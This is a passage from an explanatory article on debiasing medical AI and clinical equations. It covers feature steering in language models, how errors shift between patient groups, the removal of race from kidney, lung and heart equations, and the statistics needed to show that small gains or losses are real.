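The paper treats a lower share as better, but a fairer target would be the share among real patients. Fibroids and gestational hypertension are more common in Black women, so a stronger intervention could push the share below that target.

The method had much less effect on realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace gave the models notes that were identical except for the patient's stated race, and asked about the risk of a condition or the need for pain medication. At first, race affected the answers in all five tests. They then switched off seven race-related features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. In three tests, this did not change the effect of race. The effect fell by 0.05 from 0.51 for fibroids and by 0.03 from 0.18 for gestational hypertension, measured on the scale of the model's raw scores.

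Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the effect in four of the five tests, although it overcorrected for cocaine abuse. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that, in complex tasks, the model mixes race with clinical concepts. Switching off the clinical features too might remove more of the bias, but it would also remove information needed for the diagnosis.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, correct the model's answer instead of its activations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, and changed one word, outside the summary, that gave the patient's gender. For hypertension, this changed 53.5% of the answers. A "he" or "she" in the summary could contradict the new word, which may account for some of these changes.

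Their method compares the model's preference for yes or no at an early layer with its preference at the last layer. If the preference grows, the method strengthens it. If the model leans towards yes early on and the preference barely grows, the method pushes towards no. Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged. The method fixed 17.7% of wrong answers and spoiled 1.3% of correct ones. Most answers were already correct, so these rates imply about 390 fixed and 190 spoiled out of roughly 17,000, which raises accuracy by just over 1 percentage point.

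Inconsistency for hypertension fell to 38.0%, so more than a third of the answers still depended on one word. On the 70% of documents the researchers used for comparison, the new method fixed 146 more answers than it spoiled, while two methods that alter activations fixed only 3 and 19 more than they spoiled. The new method corrects answers that look unreliable for any reason. It doesn't identify the influence of gender, so greater consistency between genders is a side effect.

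### Pathways in the network and pathways in the world

A pathway inside a network runs from a word or pixel, through the activations, to the prediction. The patient's race or sex also affects what appears in the record, through a pathway outside the network that includes symptoms, access to care and doctors' decisions. Cutting the pathway inside the network can stop a model from reacting to the word "woman", but it can't supply the result of a test that a doctor never ordered or a symptom that nobody wrote down.

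In the earlier example, the records describe typical chest pain in 60% of men and 30% of women. Suppose the pain is the same in both, but doctors question men more carefully. A language model that ignores gender and gives everyone the men's risk for each kind of record would still predict an average risk of 8.8% for men and 6.4% for women. It would underestimate women's risk because of how doctors questioned them, even though swapping "he" and "she" in the notes would not change its predictions and researchers would find no gender feature to switch off.

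The reverse can happen too. If doctors started treating men and women alike, a model trained on older notes could still react to the word "woman", and changing its activations might then remove a real error. Swapping the word or patching the activations measures only the pathway inside the network. Measuring the pathway in the world requires information from outside the note, such as a diagnosis that specialists confirm without relying on the original doctor's questions.

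## How errors move between groups while accuracy stays level

Debiasing a model can halve its missed diagnoses in a minority group while barely changing its overall accuracy. Another model with the same accuracy can close the gap in missed diagnoses between groups by missing more cases in the majority. This difference doesn't show in overall accuracy, which combines missed diagnoses and false positives across all patients.

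### A two-group example

Suppose a hospital has 9,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 10% of each group has the disease. The baseline model has a specificity of 0.90 in both groups, but its sensitivity is 0.80 in A and 0.60 in B. Debiasing raises B's sensitivity to 0.80, lowers B's specificity to 0.88 and changes nothing in A.

| | Group A | Group B, baseline | Group B, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
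| Patients with the disease | 900 | 100 | 100 |
| Missed diagnoses | 180 | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms | 810 | 90 | 108 |
| Correct decisions | 8,010 | 870 | 872 |

Missed diagnoses in B fall from 40 to 20, but false alarms rise by 18, so B has only 2 fewer errors in total and its accuracy rises from 87.0% to 87.2%. Overall accuracy changes even less, from 88.80% to 88.82%, because B is so small that a one-point change in its accuracy changes overall accuracy by only 0.1 points.

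A harmful change can also leave overall accuracy at exactly 88.80%. If B's sensitivity fell to 0.42 and its specificity rose to 0.92, the model would miss 18 more sick patients and raise 18 fewer false alarms.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

Whether 20 more diagnoses are worth 18 more false alarms depends on the disease and on what happens to the people the model flags. Net benefit puts both errors on one scale. Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, used it to check a model that predicts depression after childbirth before a health system adopted it. The formula is:

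net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who acts at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so a false alarm has 1/9 the weight of a true positive.

At p = 10%, the debiased model gains 20 true positives, and its 18 extra false positives offset 18/9 = 2 of them. The net gain is equivalent to finding 18 more sick patients with no extra false positives. This raises B's net benefit from 0.050 to 0.068, close to A's 0.070. The harmful change would have lowered it to 0.034.

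At p = 50%, a false alarm counts as much as a missed diagnosis, and net benefit ranks models the same way accuracy does. Anyone who compares models by accuracy therefore assumes that a doctor would act only once the risk reaches 50%, which would be an unusually high threshold for ordering a heart test. In the example, the debiased model is better for any p below about 53%.

Someone still has to choose the threshold probability p, and overall net benefit can hide changes in a small group, just as overall accuracy does. Comparing net benefit between groups can also mislead. A perfect model's net benefit equals the share of patients who have the disease, so a group with less disease has a lower maximum. It is safer to compare net benefit within one group before and after debiasing.

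### Why the AUROC can miss the change

A group's AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients within that group, so it doesn't change when all their scores shift by the same amount. Suppose a model separates sick from healthy patients equally well in groups A and B, with an AUROC of 0.93 in each, but gives everyone in B a lower score. If scores follow normal curves of equal width, a shared threshold could detect 80% of the sick patients in A with a false positive rate of 10%, and 60% of those in B with a false positive rate of 3%. Lowering the threshold for B would give it the same rates as A without retraining. The AUROC over all patients would barely reflect the shift, falling only from 0.933 to 0.930.

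In the two-group example, by contrast, the model misses more of B's sick patients at the same false positive rate as in A, so it must be worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in B, with an AUROC of about 0.86. If the hospital only lowered B's threshold until sensitivity reached 0.80, false alarms in B would rise by about 130 instead of 18, and overall accuracy would fall to 87.7%. At p = 10%, detecting the extra sick patients would still be slightly worth the added false alarms. To reach 0.80 with only 18 more false alarms, debiasing has to improve the ranking itself, raising B's AUROC to about 0.92.

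Choosing a remedy therefore requires comparing the groups' false alarm rates as well as their sensitivity. If the group with more missed diagnoses has fewer false alarms, the threshold is the likely cause. If its false alarms are as common as in the other group, the model needs better information about that group.

### Shared thresholds in medical imaging

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested which of these explanations fits medical images. They took 13 public image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers for each finding. This produced 133 models, 117 of them for chest X-rays. They used more than 700,000 images from ten public datasets. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive cases in validation images.

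Two of the X-ray datasets record race, and the researchers treat each dataset as one hospital. The table shows how many of the 117 models had a statistically significant difference between groups.

| Difference between groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, by race | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate, by race | 107 | 54 |
| AUROC, by sex | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate, by sex | 93 | 55 |

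In MIMIC-CXR, the median model raised 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding for the racial group with the highest rate than for the group with the lowest. In CheXpert, the difference was 6. Chance alone would produce differences of about 4 in MIMIC-CXR and 3 in CheXpert.

Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings, as a shift in scores would produce. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the models flagged a median of 13 in 100 X-rays without the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 in 100 for white patients. They caught a median of 50 in 100 X-rays with the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients and 70 in 100 for white patients. A fairness report that listed only false positive rates would have made Hispanic or Latino patients look better served. The pattern was weaker in CheXpert, where the same racial group had both the lowest false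 positive rate and the lowest sensitivity in 48 models, compared with 39 expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

Pooling patients from different hospitals can make a threshold problem look like a ranking problem. When the researchers combined the hospitals' patients, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC, although none did within either hospital. The racial mix of patients differed between hospitals, so part of the apparent difference between racial groups was a difference between hospitals.

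Training encoders on racially balanced data did not reduce the racial gap in false positive rates. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 further encoders, some on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group and some on radiology reports without demographic words. The median racial difference in false positive rate, averaged over the hospitals, was 0.089 with the natural data, 0.096 with the balanced data, and 0.093 for an untrained encoder with random weights. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from what the encoder learns in pretraining.

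This doesn't rule out retraining in general, because every model used the same simple classifier on top of a fixed encoder, and the study didn't include debiasing penalties or retraining of the whole network. It also doesn't establish that ranking is equal across groups. In MIMIC-CXR, the median racial difference in AUROC was 0.060, but a difference typically had to reach about 0.082 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of 0.05. Age groups did differ in AUROC within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so a new threshold can't fully solve the problem there.

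Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining, although they didn't test whether separate thresholds help. That depends on whether the same score corresponds to the same risk in each group. If scores are well calibrated in each group, unequal error rates can reflect differences in risk, as in the earlier example of typical and atypical heart attack symptoms, and separate thresholds would lower net benefit. But if Hispanic patients have the finding more often than white patients with the same score, a lower threshold for Hispanic patients corrects an error. A hospital can check this by comparing how often patients in each group with scores near the threshold have the finding.

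### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. In the two-group example, a developer could lower A's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 and raise its specificity from 0.90 to about 0.92, without changing B's error rates.

| | Baseline | B improves | A gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses in A | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| Missed diagnoses in B | 40 | 20 | 40 |
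| False alarms in both groups | 900 | 918 | 720 |
| Gap in missed-diagnosis rate | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 88.80% | 88.82% | 88.80% |
| Net benefit at p = 10% | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.052 |

A paper that reports only the gap and the accuracy would make the two interventions look equally successful, even though one finds 20 more sick patients and the other misses 180 more. Reporting the missed diagnoses in each group before and after each intervention would show the difference.

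Liu and colleagues found something similar when they tried five ways of debiasing their depression model. One method weighted training patients by race and diagnosis. On data from 8,007 births at a medical center in 2019, it narrowed the difference in sensitivity between white and non-white patients from 5.6 to 3.0 percentage points, and the AUROC stayed at 0.96. But sensitivity over all patients fell from 0.95 to 0.71. Combined with the number of cases in each group, these figures imply that the gap narrowed because the missed-diagnosis rate rose slightly more for white patients, from about 3% to 28%, than for non-white patients, from about 9% to 31%.

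The reweighted model also flagged about half as many people, and false alarms fell from roughly 810 to 230. At the researchers' threshold of p = 30%, net benefit rose from about 0.050 to 0.058. But accepting more missed cases for fewer false alarms does harm overall if missing a case is worse than about three false alarms. That is probably true here, because a flag leads only to patient education, a social work referral or lifestyle advice.

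Liu and colleagues gave priority to sensitivity and rejected this version, even though it had a smaller gap than the model they chose. That model, retrained without race, kept a sensitivity of 0.94, cut false alarms to about 320 and left a gap of 4.5 points.

### Equations without race

Doctors have long used equations with a term for race to estimate kidney function, lung function and the risk of heart disease. Taking the term out removes the direct effect of race and leaves the laboratory values and other inputs. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organization, a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from such tools. The consequences for Black patients go in different directions:

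| Equation | Effect of the race term | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Kidneys look healthier | Earlier access to the transplant list |
| Lung function | Lungs look healthier | More diagnoses, and more severe ones |
| Heart disease risk | Risk looks higher | Fewer people qualify for statins, if the threshold stays the same |

In the United States, patients start to collect waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimated filtration rate falls to about 20. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, a clinical review, explains that the race term could overestimate kidney function in Black patients and so delay their listing. It also reports that the national transplant network required race-neutral estimates for new listings in 2022. If the term raised estimates by 16%, a patient with an estimate of 18 without it would have had 20.9 with it, and their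 kidneys would have had to get worse before they could start collecting waiting time.

Transplant centers also had to credit Black candidates for the waiting time they had lost. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible candidates at one center. Of these, 109 received credit, averaging 2.7 years, but 104 lacked the laboratory records to prove that they qualified. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that 721 patients in Philadelphia-area health systems moved onto or up the transplant list. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 of them received a kidney during 2023, though some might have received one anyway. Because donor kidneys are scarce, each patient who moves up the list makes someone else wait longer.

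Adoption is still incomplete, and *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes it as uneven across health systems. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations have called for race-free estimates in decisions about medication. The effect on Black patients is less clearly favourable in these decisions, because a lower estimate can lead a doctor to reduce a dose or avoid a drug. This protects patients whose kidney function is actually low but leaves others undertreated.

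Lung tests compare a patient's result with the value expected for a healthy person, and the older equations set that value lower for Black patients. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, switching to race-neutral equations increased the number of Black patients classified as having restriction (reduced lung volume) by nearly 40% and moved more than 20% of Black patients to a more severe category. In *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, normal results became less common among Black patients and more common among white and Hispanic patients.

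The new label can both help and hurt the same person. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which describes the US veterans' health service, notes that lung test results affect treatment, chemotherapy doses, disability benefits and eligibility for jobs such as firefighting. A Black patient who now counts as impaired may get earlier treatment and a disability payment but lose a job.

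The older equations for heart risk gave Black patients a higher risk than others with the same risk factors. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* warned that this could lead doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black patients. The replacement, PREVENT, leaves out race, adds kidney function and uses newer data. In 2024, Diao, Shi and colleagues used a national survey sample of 7,765 adults to estimate what would happen if doctors adopted PREVENT and kept the old treatment thresholds. Their paper, *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, projected that 14.3 million fewer people would be taking statins or qualify for them. The share would fall from 49.1% to 39.2% among Black adults and from 44.9% to 36.9% among white adults. Together with a smaller drop in blood pressure treatment, this could cause 107,000 more heart attacks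 and strokes over ten years.

Most of that drop has little to do with race. The older equations overestimated risk by 40% to 80%, according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, so the new ones lowered scores in every group. Whether patients lost eligibility also depended on how close they were to the threshold. In one primary care population, *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found that average risk scores fell most for older, male and Black patients, but statin recommendations fell proportionally most for younger, female and Black patients. Many of the older patients probably scored so far above the threshold that they stayed eligible even after a large drop.

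The projected loss didn't last, because the guideline changed its thresholds. In March 2026, the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) recommended PREVENT in place of the older equations. Doctors now consider statins from a ten-year risk of 3%. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026), this threshold was chosen because about as many people qualify at 3% under PREVENT as at 5% under the old equations, and because trials found that statins do more good than harm at that risk. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that nearly 25 million more adults are eligible than under the previous guideline, many of them middle-aged with a low ten-year risk but a high thirty-year risk.

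A second analysis, *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, found the opposite. Among 6,098 participants in a long-running heart study, statin recommendations fell from 55.2% to 50.4%. Of the 506 people who lost their recommendation, 25 later had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The thirty-year criterion probably explains much of the disagreement between the analyses. In both analyses, the choice of threshold changed more people's treatment than the race term did.

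### For and against removal

The main argument for removing race from the equations is that it is a poor stand-in for whatever causes differences in lung function. The veterans' health paper names childhood pollution and nutrition as more plausible causes than anything innate. If pollution has damaged the lungs of many apparently healthy Black adults, a race-specific norm makes the damage look normal. Race also seems to add little to prediction. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that race-adjusted lung equations don't predict clinical events better than race-neutral ones. However, who falls below a threshold can change greatly even if overall prediction stays equally good.

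The case against removal is strongest for heart disease, because a patient whose risk has social causes needs treatment as much as anyone else. Diao and colleagues cite validation data in which PREVENT underestimated risk more for Black adults than for white adults, with calibration slopes of 1.26 and 1.06 (1 is ideal). If those slopes held at every level of risk, a score of 6% would mean about 7.6% for a Black adult and 6.4% for a white adult. The old equations' slopes, 0.56 and 0.52, were more equal but much less accurate. The new equations therefore improved calibration in both groups while widening the gap between them, the reverse of levelling down. The remaining error matters because underestimating risk leads to missed treatment.

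Measuring the causes directly would in principle meet both arguments, but the substitutes for race aren't yet good enough. In the primary care study, Black patients still had some of the largest drops in estimated risk when researchers added a measure of neighbourhood deprivation to PREVENT. The US Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS, 2023) lists options short of removing race, such as telling clinicians how it affects a result, and warns that alternatives need data that may be hard to get. For kidneys, the most useful data would be direct measurements of filtration in Black and non-Black patients whose estimates are near 20, where a small error determines who can join the list.

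## Whether a small gain exceeds the noise

Researchers often report that a debiased model gained about 0.01 in accuracy or AUROC, or that it lost nothing. Chance alone can easily produce a difference this small. Statistical tests can show whether chance is a plausible explanation, but they assume the recorded diagnoses are correct. If those diagnoses are biased, a gain that passes every test may only mean that the model matches the biased labels more closely.

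### What an error bar covers

A model's measured score depends partly on which patients happen to be in the test set. Training adds more variation because a neural network starts from random weights, so a different random seed produces a slightly different model. A new split of the data changes both the patients the model learns from and those it is tested on. Each common type of error bar covers only part of this noise.

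| Error bar | Noise it covers | Noise it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval from one test set | Test patients | Seed, split, tuning, selection |
| Standard deviation over seeds, with one split | Seed | Test patients, split, tuning, selection |
| Standard deviation over splits or cross-validation folds | A mixture of training patients, test patients and usually seed | Tuning, selection |

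The last row is hard to interpret because the folds share most of their training patients, so their results aren't independent.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, separate uncertainty about one trained model from uncertainty about the procedure that trained it. A hospital buying a finished model mainly needs the first kind. A claim that a debiasing method improves accuracy is about the procedure, so a researcher who makes it needs several training runs as well as a confidence interval that accounts for the choice of test patients. Three runs are rarely enough, because even if their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.005, the 95% interval for the average extends about 0.012 on either side.

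An average over runs can also obscure how much a method's effect varies. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, simulated patient data for 16 diseases, with three runs per disease, and tested two corrections on the finished models. Setting separate thresholds for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. Recalibrating the scores within each group narrowed the gap in 19 runs and widened it in 28. The average effect of recalibration was indistinguishable from zero, but a hospital that used it would get the result of a single run, in which the gap could narrow or widen.

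Ordinary error bars don't include the effects of tuning and selection. A method whose developers try fifty settings will tend to beat a baseline they train once, even if the method does nothing useful. This may be why most methods in Tan and colleagues' image benchmark didn't reliably beat a carefully tuned baseline.

Picking the best of several methods can also produce an apparent gain. Suppose ten debiasing methods are exactly as accurate as the baseline, and chance moves each measured difference independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the ten will appear to gain about 0.015 on average. A confidence interval around its score doesn't correct for this selection effect. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the best method on validation data and using the test patients only once, for the final comparison.

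### How many published gains could be chance

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, checked how often this kind of noise could explain published results. They examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. Of these, 126 were about classifying images and 221 were about outlining structures in them (segmentation). More than 80% of the papers claimed that a new method beat existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers ran a significance test. None of the classification papers gave a standard deviation for an independent test set.

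In the classification papers, the median difference in accuracy between the two best methods was 0.01, and the median test set had 500 images. The researchers calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was really as good as the winner or better. This takes three steps:

1. Count the images that only the winner classified correctly and the images that only the runner-up classified correctly.
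2. Start from a flat prior, which treats all possible combinations of error rates as equally likely, and update it with these counts.
3. Draw many pairs of true accuracies from the updated distribution, and record how often the winner's is no higher than the runner-up's.

Papers rarely report the counts in the first step. The researchers therefore estimated how often two models are both correct, using five types of network on 12 other imaging tasks. They took the median, which was 67% of images. Suppose two methods have accuracies of 80% and 79% on 500 images. If both are correct on 67%, the winner alone is correct on 13%, or 65 images, and the runner-up alone on 12%, or 60 images. A split of 65 to 60 is weak evidence that the winner is better, and the probability that it isn't really better is about 33%.

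The calculation was possible for 43 of the classification papers. In 86% of these, the probability of a false claim exceeded 5%, and in 58% it exceeded 30%. The figures for segmentation were lower, at 53% and 25%, partly because every pixel gives some information about performance. The 86% is the share of classification papers with too little evidence to bring the probability of a false claim down to 5%, not the share of claims that are false.

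The assumed 67% is the weakest part of the study. Two methods with accuracies of 90% and 89% must both be correct on at least 79% of images, so the researchers used 79%, the possible value closest to 67%. This implies that the two models never make a mistake on the same image. But real models tend to fail on the same difficult cases, especially a debiased model and its baseline, which usually share a design and training data. If these two models were both correct on 87% of 500 images, the probability of a false claim would fall from about 31% to 16%.

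That is still well above 5%, and the main conclusion held when the researchers repeated the analysis with 47% and 83% instead of 67%. The flat prior may even make the results too favourable to new methods. If most new methods barely differ from old ones, a more sceptical prior would raise the probability of a false claim.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that a gain of 0.01 in accuracy requires a test set of at least 4,000 images, eight times the median. In the example with accuracies of 80% and 79%, however, the probability of a false claim would still be about 10% with 4,000 images, and reducing it to 5% would take about 6,800.

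### How precise a single score is

André and colleagues studied how well confidence intervals work in practice. They took the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks, and did the same for segmentation. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's outputs and treated it as the truth. They drew 10,000 artificial test sets of each size and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true score.

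Classification typically needed about 250 images for an interval 0.1 wide (±0.05). An interval 0.05 wide (±0.025) took about 1,000 images for balanced accuracy and more than 1,000 for AUROC. A typical test set of 500 images is therefore too small to measure one model's AUROC to within 0.025, let alone 0.01.

The percentile bootstrap was the most robust method overall. It randomly resamples the test cases many times, recalculates the score each time and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, was more reliable for accuracy measured on 25 or fewer cases. It also works for sensitivity, which is a proportion too and is often calculated from few patients.

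With 50 test images, the accuracy interval performed unusually badly only on imbalanced datasets. Most diseases are rare enough to cause this imbalance, so a clinical study may need more patients than these figures suggest.

### Comparing two models on the same patients

An interval for each model is less useful than an interval for the difference between them. Suppose a baseline and a debiased model each classify the same 500 patients:

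| | Baseline correct | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Debiased model correct** | 382 | 23 |
| **Debiased model wrong** | 18 | 77 |

The baseline is correct for 400 of the 500 patients and the debiased model for 405, an accuracy gain of 0.01. The models disagree on 41 patients, or about 8%. The other 459 provide no evidence about which model is better, since both models are right or both are wrong.

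McNemar's test uses only the 41 disagreements. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would have a 50% chance of favoring either model. A split at least as uneven as 23 to 18 would then occur about 53% of the time, so the gain is compatible with chance.

An interval also shows how large the true difference could be. If b is the number of patients only the debiased model gets right, c the number only the baseline gets right and n the number of patients, then

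difference = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Here the difference is 0.01 and the standard error is about 0.013. The 95% interval runs from about −0.015 to 0.035, so the debiased model could be anywhere from 1.5 percentage points worse than the baseline to 3.5 points better.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.01 when the models disagree on 8% of patients, a study needs about 6,300 patients. With 4,000, the chance is only about 61%. A study needs more patients to reliably detect a true gain of 0.01 than to distinguish an observed gain of 0.01 from noise, because a true gain of 0.01 will look smaller than that in about half of all test sets. The required number also depends heavily on how often the models disagree. If debiasing changes so few predictions that the models disagree on only 2% of patients, about 1,600 are enough.

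McNemar's test works for yes-or-no results such as accuracy or sensitivity. For AUROC, calibration error or net benefit, researchers can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 500 patients at random from the 500 in the test set, allowing repeats.
2. Score both models on this same draw and record the difference.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

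Both models should be scored on the same draw because an unusually difficult set of patients lowers both scores, and most of that shared noise cancels in the difference. If a patient contributed several X-rays or hospital visits, the draw should include all of them or none. Otherwise, the interval will be too narrow.

This cancellation is also why two models' accuracies can differ significantly even when their separate confidence intervals overlap. Suppose the baseline is correct for 400 of 500 patients and the debiased model for 411. Their separate 95% intervals, about 0.765 to 0.835 and 0.788 to 0.856, overlap for most of their length. But if the models disagree on only 15 patients and the debiased model is correct for 13 of them, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.007, which is fairly strong evidence of a real difference.

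A study of missed diagnoses should test them directly rather than rely on overall accuracy. In the earlier two-group example, the debiased model found 20 more of the 100 sick patients in group B, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.02 points, a change no realistic study could detect. But if that gain came from finding 25 patients whom the baseline missed and missing 5 whom it had found, McNemar's test among the sick patients would give a p-value of about 0.0003.

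### Why gaps are noisier

Even a large test set may contain few patients with the disease in each group. If a disease affects 5% of a group, 1,000 patients from that group include 50 cases. If the classifier's sensitivity in those cases is 0.70, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

Comparing the best and worst of several groups makes the noise worse, because it picks out the luckiest and unluckiest results. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 0.70 in each of eight groups, with 50 cases per group. The expected gap between the highest and lowest measured sensitivity is about 18 percentage points. On a new set of patients, the group that did worst will probably look better even without any intervention.

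Roy and colleagues calculate the smallest gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting. With the usual 5% significance level, the formula is approximately

smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the sensitivity and n is the number of cases in the smallest group. With 50 cases and a sensitivity of 0.70, this gives 26 points. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 1,300 cases in each group. The researchers put the requirement for a 5-point gap at roughly 8,000 patients per group, although their own table shows a power of 73% at that size, not 80%.

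None of the 78 groups in their simulated data was that large, and the median group had 308 test patients. The average gap in error rates between age groups was 11 points, and the gap wasn't statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest detectable gap was 33 points, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether the model treated age groups equally. The average gap was larger for race than for food security (27 points against 19) but significant for fewer diseases (11 against 16), because the smallest racial group had only about nine cases. The patients are synthetic, so the gaps have no clinical meaning, but the same arithmetic applies to real patients.

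A reduction in a gap needs its own test. Suppose groups A and B each have 50 patients with the disease, and debiasing has these effects:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found by the baseline | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) |
| New cases found after debiasing | 2 | 5 |
| Cases lost after debiasing | 3 | 2 |
| Cases found by the debiased model | 39 (78%) | 33 (66%) |

The gap falls by 8 points, from 20 to 12, a 40% reduction. But the 95% interval for that reduction runs from about −5 to 21 points, so the true gap could have grown. Only 12 patients received a different prediction, and the result depends on a few of them.

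Testing whether each gap differs from zero doesn't show whether debiasing narrowed the gap. A 20-point gap may be statistically significant before debiasing and a 12-point gap not significant afterwards, even though the 8-point change is well within the noise. The reported fall from 0.41 to 0.31 with CMAC-MMD across eight glaucoma groups, one with only 37 cases, needs a direct test of the change itself.

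A paired bootstrap can estimate the noise if it resamples patients within each group and recalculates both gaps on every draw. It works best when the researchers name the two groups in advance. If each draw instead compares whichever groups come out highest and lowest, resampling adds noise that tends to widen both gaps.

### Showing that accuracy did not fall

Many debiasing papers report "no significant loss of accuracy", but a study with few patients will rarely find a significant loss even if there is one. In the example with 500 patients, the margin of error was 2.5 points. Even if the two models had scored the same, the debiased model's true accuracy could still be 2 points lower.

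To show that debiasing causes no meaningful loss, researchers need a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they agree to accept, such as 0.01. The interval for the difference must then exclude any larger loss. An interval from −0.006 to 0.004 passes. An interval from −0.015 to 0.035 fails, even though the debiased model scored higher. An interval from −0.008 to −0.002 passes, even though it shows that the debiased model is slightly worse.

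Ruling out a loss in accuracy larger than a chosen margin takes as many patients as proving a gain of the same size. If two equally accurate models disagree on 8% of patients, a study needs about 6,300 patients for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 0.01. Doubling the margin cuts that number to about a quarter. Because a wider margin is easier to meet, researchers who choose it after seeing the results can make almost any model pass.

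Sensitivity also needs a margin in each group, because overall accuracy can hold steady while missed diagnoses increase in one group. From time to time, the hospital should compare its current model with the original. If it updates the model five times and accepts a loss of 0.01 each time, it can lose 0.05 in total without failing a test.

### The heart attack result

Kashyap and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.812 (95% interval 0.796 to 0.825) for their baseline heart attack model. After resampling, they report 0.809 (0.794 to 0.825), though their table lists 0.808 (0.793 to 0.825).

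They give no interval for the difference and set no non-inferiority margin. The interval for the difference depends on how strongly the two models' scores would be correlated across test sets. This correlation can't be calculated from the models' separate intervals, so the table shows approximate results for several possible values.

| Correlation between the two AUROCs | Interval for a difference of −0.003 (text) | Interval for a difference of −0.004 (table) |
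|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.024 to 0.018 | −0.026 to 0.018 |
| 0.5 | −0.018 to 0.012 | −0.019 to 0.011 |
| 0.9 | −0.010 to 0.004 | −0.011 to 0.003 |
| 0.95 | −0.008 to 0.002 | −0.009 to 0.001 |

With a margin of 0.01, the resampled model fails at a correlation of 0.5 and passes at 0.95. At 0.9, it barely passes with the figure from the text and fails with the figure from the table. The correlation is probably high because both models learned from the same records and were tested on the same patients, so a loss of more than 0.02 is unlikely. But the published figures don't rule out a loss of 0.01 or more. Kashyap and colleagues could settle this with a paired bootstrap on the predictions they already have.

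Other uncertainties would remain. The paper doesn't give the number of heart attacks in the test set, although the width of the intervals suggests roughly 1,000. Intervals computed by resampling test patients also leave out the effect of training on a different sample.

Selection may also have contributed, because the researchers compared ten interventions on the same held-out patients and reported only the better of two versions of resampling. It probably had little effect on this AUROC, since most of the other interventions scored far lower. It is a greater concern for their conclusion that removing the direct effect need not reduce performance for heart attack and schizophrenia, because with ten candidates for each disease, one may look good by luck. Testing the chosen method on new patients would show whether the result holds.

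### Neutral edits for language models

Language models add another source of noise because their answers can change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. A common test for bias changes the patient's gender or race in a clinical note and counts how many answers change, but some of those answers might have changed after any edit.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence. Without the second figure, a reader could easily take the first as evidence of substantial gender bias.

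For their main comparisons, they made the neutral edit about as large as the demographic one. If changing the gender replaced 3% of the words or word parts, a second model paraphrased the original text until about 3% of it had changed. They also tried adding an irrelevant sentence to the start of the text. For each note, they compared how far the two edits moved the model's answer probabilities, then tested whether the demographic edit moved them further on average.

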